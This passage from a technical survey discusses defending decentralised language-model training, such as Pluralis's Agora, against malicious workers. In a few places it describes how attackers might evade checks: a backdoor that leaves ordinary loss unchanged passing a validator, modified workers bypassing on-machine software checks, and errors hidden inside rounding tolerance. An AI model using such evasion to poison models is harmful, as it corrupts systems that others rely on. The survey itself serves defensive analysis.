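Every worker downloads all the selected updates individually, so a median would need no extra traffic. But it would fail because each worker saves bandwidth by sending only 64 of every 4,096 values and leaving the rest at zero. With 17 workers, each parameter receives an average of 0.27 non-zero values, so its median would nearly always be zero and the model would hardly learn. Rescaling whole updates avoids this problem.

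The validator tests what an update does to the model, whereas a median or Krum only compares updates with one another. In principle, the validator can reject a harmful update even if most workers sent similar ones. But the workers have to trust the validator, and a backdoor that doesn't affect the loss on ordinary text could pass the test.

The finished model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older Llama 2 70B. The run evidently avoided serious corruption, but this is weak evidence that it could withstand attacks, because nobody knows how many of the workers were malicious. The gap between 24.4 and 16.9 updates doesn't show how many were bad, because the limit of 20 per round excluded some regardless of quality.

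### Controlling who joins in Agora

*AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) describes a system that relies mainly on checks at the point of entry. The company Pluralis Research used it in May and June 2026 to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, about 60 at a time. Most had consumer graphics cards. The run was 63% as efficient as a centralised system with H100 GPUs.

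Agora splits the model's layers into seven stages and gives each stage to a group of workers. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, and outside workers joined the five in between. The workers in a stage train separately. Every 20 steps, they average 5% of their weights, a different 5% each time, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps. Only Pluralis's machines calculate the averages, which prevents an outside worker from returning a false average.

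The average has no robust rule, and gives more weight to workers that have processed more examples. Agora's protection comes from other measures:

- An admission service checks that the joining machine runs an unmodified copy of the software and has a login.
- Admitted machines receive short-lived credentials, so Pluralis can remove one by refusing to renew them.
- The software shuts itself down if its gradients contain invalid values or if it misses two of three averaging rounds.
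- Each worker clips its own gradient before updating its weights.

These measures work well against accidents. If a chip computes a huge gradient, clipping limits the damage before the worker's weights enter the average. They are less reliable against an attacker, because the owner of a machine may find a way around software checks that run on it. A modified worker could then send any weights and overstate how many examples it had processed.

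A robust rule would not fully solve this problem, because it needs an honest majority and about 12 of the 16 workers in each middle stage were outside workers.

Avraham and colleagues tested how Agora handles missing updates by making workers hang or quit during averaging. These tests did not cover false updates. In trials with a smaller model, training slowed when fewer than about 85% of the expected workers completed the averaging rounds, and recovered once the faulty workers had left.

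### Corruption between stages

Splitting a model into stages also lets attackers corrupt the updates of honest workers. A worker passes its intermediate results to the next stage, and if these are wrong, honest workers in later stages will compute wrong gradients from them. Suppose one in 16 workers is corrupted in each of Agora's five middle stages, and work is divided equally among workers. About 23% of the batches that an honest worker in one of those stages handles would also pass through a corrupted worker in another. Every honest update would be partly wrong, so comparing the updates within a stage would no longer separate good updates from bad ones.

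*Go With The Flow* (2025), which describes a system for training a model split into stages across machines that may crash, acknowledges that random intermediate results could prevent the model from converging. It calls research on Byzantine workers in decentralised language-model training "non-existent". This overlooks the test by Gorbunov and colleagues with ALBERT-large, although each machine in that test held the whole model.

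Some developers of staged systems use payments to encourage honest work. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a system, also built on Bittensor, in which validators continually measure each worker's contribution and pay in proportion to it. An earlier version gave the whole reward to the best model, which encouraged workers to keep their models to themselves. Proportional payment discourages laziness and copying, but someone who gains more from damaging the model than from the reward could still attack.

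A validator can check the work more directly by recomputing a sample of it, as in the design by Gorbunov and colleagues. But Agora's outside workers used at least five models of graphics card, so a validator would have to accept small rounding differences. An attacker could then hide small errors within that margin.
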